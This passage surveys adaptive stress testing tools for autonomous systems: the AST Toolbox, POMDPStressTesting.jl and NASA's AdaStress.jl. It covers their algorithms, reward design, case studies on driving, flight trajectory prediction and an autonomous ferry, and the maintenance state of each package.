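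In the easy scenario, a pedestrian who just keeps walking gets hit, so the best possible score is 0. The tutorial's pedestrian starts at the same distance, which suggests the sample run's best crash, which scored −102, included a lot of unnecessary disturbance.

### Moving a failure from a cheap simulator to an expensive one

The backward algorithm starts with a run that ends in failure. It first trains a network from a point near the end, where only a few more disturbances are needed to cause the failure. Once the network can do that, the starting point moves earlier and earlier until the network can cause the failure from the beginning of the run. The network still tries random variations during training, so it can find a better path than the original. In the Go-Explore study, the algorithm improved every failure that Koren and Kochenderfer gave it.

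In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) saved time on detailed simulators by searching for a crash in a crude simulator, then using the backward algorithm to adapt that crash to a more detailed one. If the algorithm moved the starting point five times in a row without finding a failure, they discarded the crash as a product of the crude simulator's errors.

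| What the crude simulator simplified | Crude steps | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Detailed steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| All values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter on the car's noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No simulated laser scanner (lidar) | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

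In the first three cases, the method takes more steps in total, crude and detailed, than the direct search, so it saves time only if a crude step runs much faster than a detailed one. Reusing the network trained on the crude simulator reduced the detailed steps in these cases to 15,230, 2,840 and 2,750. In other trials, a reused network found no failure, and Koren and colleagues advise starting over with a new network when that happens. They also warn that the method may miss failures that have no counterpart in the crude simulator.

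Finally, they connected the Toolbox to DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator. After 265,450 steps in the Toolbox's own simulator, the search found a crash in DriveSim in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. They report no search run directly in DriveSim for comparison. The test shows that the Toolbox can work with an industrial simulator, but it provides no evidence about a real driving system because the car was still the simple driver model.

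Of these studies, only the 2021 one names the Toolbox as its software. The 2018 and 2019 experiments with neural networks ran in rllab. The Go-Explore paper does not name its software, although the Toolbox includes a version of the algorithm based on that paper.

### The same unavoidable crash, again and again

In two of the three scenarios from 2018, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the crash. The only improvement the scenarios suggested was for the car to look beyond the kerb, because in the second it ignored someone about to step into the road. They proposed counting a crash as a failure event only when the car is at fault.

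In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues used software based on the Toolbox to search for 25 failures in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

They tested two changes to the reward separately. The first adds a bonus for failures whose paths differ from the best ones found so far. With this bonus, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in four the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed the leading car too closely. The bonus gives up some likelihood for variety, so the top result may no longer be the most likely failure.

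The other change uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules used to assign blame for a crash. A crash counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In most of the resulting crashes, the car was at fault for over a quarter of the time steps. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. The share of blame is higher partly because the new definition excludes blameless crashes, but the search did find crashes that meet it. The user has to choose suitable rules and limits, which affect the kinds of failure found.

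### Maintenance

The Toolbox appears to be dormant. In August 2025, the repository for Stanford Intelligent Systems Lab's *Adaptive Stress Testing Toolbox* (2018) had 22 open issues, and its code had not changed since 8 December 2022. In the readme, the lab still described the package as under active development. The lab also told users to install it only through Docker, which runs software in a container with its own fixed set of dependencies, because updates to some underlying packages had caused conflicts. It said it was working on a fix.

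The instructions for the ordinary Python installer are still on the page below the notice, and a new user could easily follow them by mistake. The tutorial also uses commands from version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Version 2 moved those commands to a compatibility module in 2019, so updating the package would probably mean rewriting part of it. SISL has since started another Python package, the *ASTRA-RL Toolbox* (2025), but it tests language models and does not replace the older Toolbox for vehicle simulators.

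## Two later Julia tools: POMDPStressTesting.jl and NASA's AdaStress.jl

Robert Moss contributed to the AST Toolbox before writing another package, POMDPStressTesting.jl. Moss's stated reasons for switching to Julia were better performance and access to POMDPs.jl, a family of Julia packages for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the decision-maker sees only part of the state. A solver written for POMDPs.jl works on any problem that follows its conventions, so Moss could use the family's existing tree search. POMDPStressTesting.jl also includes the deep learning solvers TRPO and PPO, the cross-entropy method, and random search as a baseline. Moss's paper doesn't compare the package's speed with the Toolbox's.

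### What a user of Moss's package writes

Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, pairs the black box with a *gray box*, which reveals a little more, such as how likely each random event is. The package applies these terms to two parts of one simulation. The system under test is the black box, and the simulated environment around it is the gray box. A user writes functions for both:

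| Part | Function | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Environment (gray box) | `environment` | Lists the random inputs and their probability distributions |
| | `transition!` | Advances the simulation and returns the likelihood of what happened |
| System under test (black box) | `initialize!` | Returns everything to the start |
| | `evaluate!` | Runs the system and returns the likelihood, the miss distance and whether it failed |
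| | `distance`, `isevent` | Return the miss distance and the failure check separately |
| | `isterminal` | Reports whether the run is over |

This split lets a manufacturer keep its software closed as long as the tester has a probability model of the surroundings. The functions can also call a program written in C++, Python or MATLAB.

The user then chooses what the solver controls. SISL's *Guide* calls the two options `ASTSeedAction` and `ASTSampleAction`. With seed actions, the solver picks a random seed, as in Lee's package, and the user's `transition!` function draws the disturbances. With sample actions, the package draws the disturbances from the listed distributions and passes them to `transition!`, which must apply them. Seeds suit a simulator whose random inputs are hard to access, while direct sampling gives finer control.

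Despite its name, `solve` only prepares the solver. The search starts with `search!`, which returns the best sequence of actions it found. `playback` then replays that sequence so the user can inspect the failure.

### A flight planner that answers only at the end

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues used the package on a commercial product still in development. A flight management system guides an airliner along its route. Its trajectory predictor takes a complete flight plan, including airports, waypoints and winds, and calculates the path the aircraft will fly. The team, which included engineers from GE, looked for turns whose stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by their angle and radius.

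ACAS X reacts every second, but the predictor runs only once, on a finished plan. The team judged that rerunning it after each new waypoint would take too much computation and was unnecessary. Their search chose 12 waypoints and the wind at each, then ran the predictor once, and every step before that run earned zero reward. The tree search passed the final reward back to all the choices in the tree that led to it, so it could still learn which early waypoints were promising.

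They also changed the reward. A run without a failure scored log p − d, where p is the likelihood of the plan and d is the miss distance. A run with a failure scored 100 times that amount. The miss distance is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of 10 feet to the largest error, so it is negative for a failure and falls as the error grows. This version rewards severity as well as likelihood, so its highest-scoring run may not be the most likely failure.

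The multiplier can also make a small failure score worse than a non-failure, because multiplying by 100 helps only when the severity term is larger than the likelihood penalty. Suppose the log-likelihood is −200 and the logarithms are natural. An error of 18,000 feet scores about 55,000. An error of 27 feet is also a failure but scores −10,000, while an error of 9 feet, which is not a failure, scores about −210. The search would therefore tend to avoid small failures.

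The team compared four ways of choosing 5,000 plans. Direct Monte Carlo drew them at random from the same model of waypoints and winds. The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts its sampling distribution towards the best plans found so far. The team gave it a head start by placing waypoints about 1 nautical mile apart instead of 50. The last baseline sampled real routes from a navigational database, which the developers were already using for tests.

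| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure | Likelihood of failures relative to Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes from the database | 0 | none | none |
| Monte Carlo | 5 | run 128 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | run 61 | 13.1 |

The count of 4,394 failures overstates the number of separate faults, because after about 500 runs the search began to exploit failures it had already found. Moss and colleagues note that some of the failures differ only slightly. The order in which the methods found their first failures is also weak evidence. Monte Carlo was lucky to find one by run 128, since its overall rate was one failure in 1,000 runs, and another set of random numbers could easily change the ranking.

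The paper's formula divides one log-likelihood by another, but the figures in the last column make sense only as ratios of likelihoods. The Monte Carlo average is based on only five failures.

Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. Only the tree search also found failures in which the waypoints were close but not identical. In one, two waypoints lay about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. The developers could investigate that as a software fault, but its effect on a flight is unknown. Moss and colleagues write that determining the effect would require running each case in a simulation of the full system, including the aircraft's dynamics and guidance.

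### AdaStress.jl uses the same words differently

Rory Lipkis and Adrian Agogino maintain AdaStress.jl at NASA, and Lee directed its creation. The package borrows the terms "black box" and "gray box" from Moss but applies them to whole simulators. According to the package's JuliaHub page, a black-box simulation hides its random variables and accepts only a seed, while a gray-box simulation makes them available so the solver can choose their values.

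| | POMDPStressTesting.jl | AdaStress.jl |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The system under test | A simulator that accepts seeds |
| Gray box | The environment around it | A simulator that accepts disturbances |
| What the user provides | Both | One or the other |

AdaStress's black box therefore corresponds roughly to Moss's seed actions, and its gray box to sample actions. NASA warns that code written for one package will not run in the other without changes.

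Black-box and gray-box simulators must both define five functions: `reset!` restarts the simulation, `step!` advances it, `isterminal` reports whether it has ended, `isevent` reports whether a failure has occurred, and `distance` returns the distance to failure. A gray-box simulator must also define `environment`, which lists the distributions. Either kind can define `observe`, which returns the part of the state that the solver may see.

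AdaStress normally takes the distance at each step instead of one miss distance for the whole run, and by default it rewards changes in that distance, which guides the solver during the run. For a system that can be judged only at the end, like the flight planner, the user turns on the `episodic` setting and reports the smallest distance in the run.

### Likelihood without a fixed cost per step

By default, AdaStress scores each disturbance by taking its log density and subtracting the log density at the peak of the distribution. The most likely disturbance therefore scores zero, and any other has a negative score. For a normal distribution, a disturbance z standard deviations from the mean scores −z²/2. NASA calls this setting `marginalize`, although it is unrelated to marginal probability.

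The subtraction matters when runs differ in length. In an example from NASA's documentation, wind has a standard deviation of 0.05. Its density at the mean is about 8, so with raw densities every calm step would add log 8, or about 2.08, to the score, and the search would favour long runs. If the simulator measured the same wind in units a hundred times smaller, each calm step would lower the score instead. Relative likelihood removes this dependence on units.

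It can also change which failure ranks highest. On the Walk1D problem with a limit of 30 steps, the best failure by raw density takes seven steps of about 1.43. By AdaStress's default measure, the best failure takes all 30 steps, each a third of a unit long. Users who compare results from different packages need to check which measure each one used. A black-box simulator calculates its own log-likelihood, so its author presumably has to do the subtraction.

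NASA suggests an event bonus of 375, based on the relative measure. This is enough to cover a disturbance of five standard deviations (12.5) at each of 30 steps. It assumes one disturbance per step, and three independent disturbances per step would require 1,125 for the same allowance.

The default bonus is 0, so users need to set it. The documentation's table calls the setting `event_bonus`, but its one-line example uses `reward_bonus`. The longer form, `problem.reward.event_bonus = 1000.0`, matches the table and is safer to copy.

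### Finding failures or learning to cause them

AdaStress has local and global solvers. Local solvers return a list of failures, usually from one fixed starting state. They include Monte Carlo tree search and plain Monte Carlo search, which samples at random and serves as a baseline. By default, both run 1,000 simulations and keep the ten best.

Global solvers learn a *policy*, a rule that takes an observation of the simulation and returns the next disturbance. The user can apply the policy from a new starting state without another search. Q-learning stores its policy in a table, which limits it to small problems. With the default ten intervals per variable, a table for six state variables would need a million cells.

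Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses neural networks instead. One network chooses disturbances, and two others estimate how much reward will follow. The algorithm also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its choices, so it keeps trying alternatives. By default, SAC trains for 40,000 simulator steps with a discount factor of 0.999. This reduces a reward at the end of a 50-step run by about 5%, so a user who wants the undiscounted objective has to set the factor to 1.

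A global solver is meant to produce failures from any starting state, but it isn't guaranteed to do so, although NASA writes that it can. Its policy always returns a disturbance, which the system may survive. Similarly, the Toolbox's general network found no crash from seven of its 32 test points.

With either kind of solver, `replay!` recreates a run. It can also run the simulator with random disturbances or none, so the user can see how often the system fails without an adversary.

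### Keeping the simulator separate

AdaStress can run the solver and the simulator as separate programs that exchange messages through an `ASTServer` and an `ASTClient`. A team whose simulator is written in another language needs to rewrite only the interface. This setup can also connect incompatible versions of Julia or spread the work across several processors.

It also lets a company have its system tested without handing over the simulator. The two programs can exchange very little data, and encryption can obscure that data further. The solver still has to receive how likely each step was, how close the run came to failure and whether it failed. With a black-box simulator, an outside tester might see only these results and a list of seeds, and the company would have to replay the seeds to find out what went wrong.

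### Proofs about a learned estimate

After training SAC, a user can run an experimental analysis called policy-value verification. It combines the policy and value networks into one function that estimates the value of every state. The user sets a condition on that value, and the algorithm divides the state space into smaller and smaller regions. It sorts them into those where the condition provably holds, those where it provably fails, and those it cannot decide at the chosen precision.

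These proofs are about the neural networks, so if the networks learned to estimate the danger in some region poorly, a proof can give a false impression of safety. NASA's example is a requirement that the chance of failure stay below one in a billion, which the user would translate into a limit on the value. NASA calls the validity of this approach "still uncertain" and recommends its results only for "casual and nonrigorous analysis", so they would not support a certification claim.

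Lipkis and Agogino have also worked on estimating failure rates by sampling. Their poster *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* uses a learned failure policy to build a new distribution of disturbances that makes failures common. The estimate then corrects for this. For example, a failing sequence that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original model counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method still requires a distribution that covers the important ways of failing. The poster does not name AdaStress as its software.

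### Who runs the code

The most detailed outside study of AdaStress concerns milliAmpere 2, a small electric ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, during a three-week trial in 2022. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested an earlier version of its collision avoidance system, which changes the ferry's speed but not its course. The solver controlled the speed and heading of other boats and the noise in the ferry's tracking.

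At first, most collisions involved a boat ramming the stationary ferry. Vatle and colleagues therefore counted a collision as a failure only if the ferry was moving. They then built the simulator in both of AdaStress's forms, black-box and gray-box, and ran 50,000 simulations with each. The black-box version found 4,035 failures (8.1% of runs), and the gray-box version found 4,493 (9.0%).

They conclude that a tester with a closed simulator loses little by using seeds. This conclusion is reasonable for this problem, but the comparison covers one type of scenario and counts failures without comparing their likelihoods. It also has no random-sampling baseline, so it doesn't show how much either search helped. The new definition still allowed some contrived crashes. In one, a boat heading almost due west turned almost due south, towards the ferry, seven seconds before the collision.

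NASA has connected AdaStress to fmdtools, its Python package for simulating faults in engineered systems. In NASA's notebook *fmdtools-AdaStress integration*, Julia directly calls a Python model of a water pump, and AdaStress searches for pump faults. Random search did better than tree search. With 1,000 simulations each, its ten best runs scored from 207 to 213, compared with 203 to 207 for tree search. This was one trial on a small example, so it is weak evidence about the solvers in general. The notebook opens with a warning that it may not run correctly.

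NASA's software engineering handbook also lists AdaStress and names the agency's Ames Research Center as its user. The entry links to an earlier version in Lee's own repository rather than to the package that Lipkis and Agogino maintain. The earlier version combined stress testing with *grammar-based decision trees*, a method for finding patterns that explain a collection of failures.

The flight planner is the main published application of POMDPStressTesting.jl. Moss wrote in 2021 that the developers were using this work to find problems, and that research on autonomous cars and lunar rovers was under way.

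Published uses of any of the four packages in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, although researchers still build on the method. Sitorus and colleagues took their solver for testing ships from Stable-Baselines3, a general Python library for reinforcement learning. They wanted a policy that would work across many traffic situations, which Lee's tree search does not provide.

Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026) used Lee's tree search over seeds in *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, but they wrote their own Python code and had nearly the opposite purpose. They plan tests that age a computer chip enough to measure its wear without destroying it. In their simulations, the share of successful tests rose from 20% in the first 500 iterations to 54% in the last 500. The full search took about 38 hours on one laptop processor core.

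### Releases and upkeep

POMDPStressTesting.jl appears to be dormant. In mid-2026, Ecosyste.ms still listed version 1.0.1, published more than four years earlier, as the latest release. The repository had last changed on 6 February 2024 and had seven open issues. Moss had made 166 of its 168 commits, so the package depends heavily on one person.

Less information is available about AdaStress.jl. An undated registry entry lists both its first and latest releases as about two years old. The ferry study used version 0.1.0 with Julia 1.7.3, and that version may be the only release the entry covers. Anyone starting a new project should check NASA's repository for later changes and run one of the included examples before connecting a simulator.
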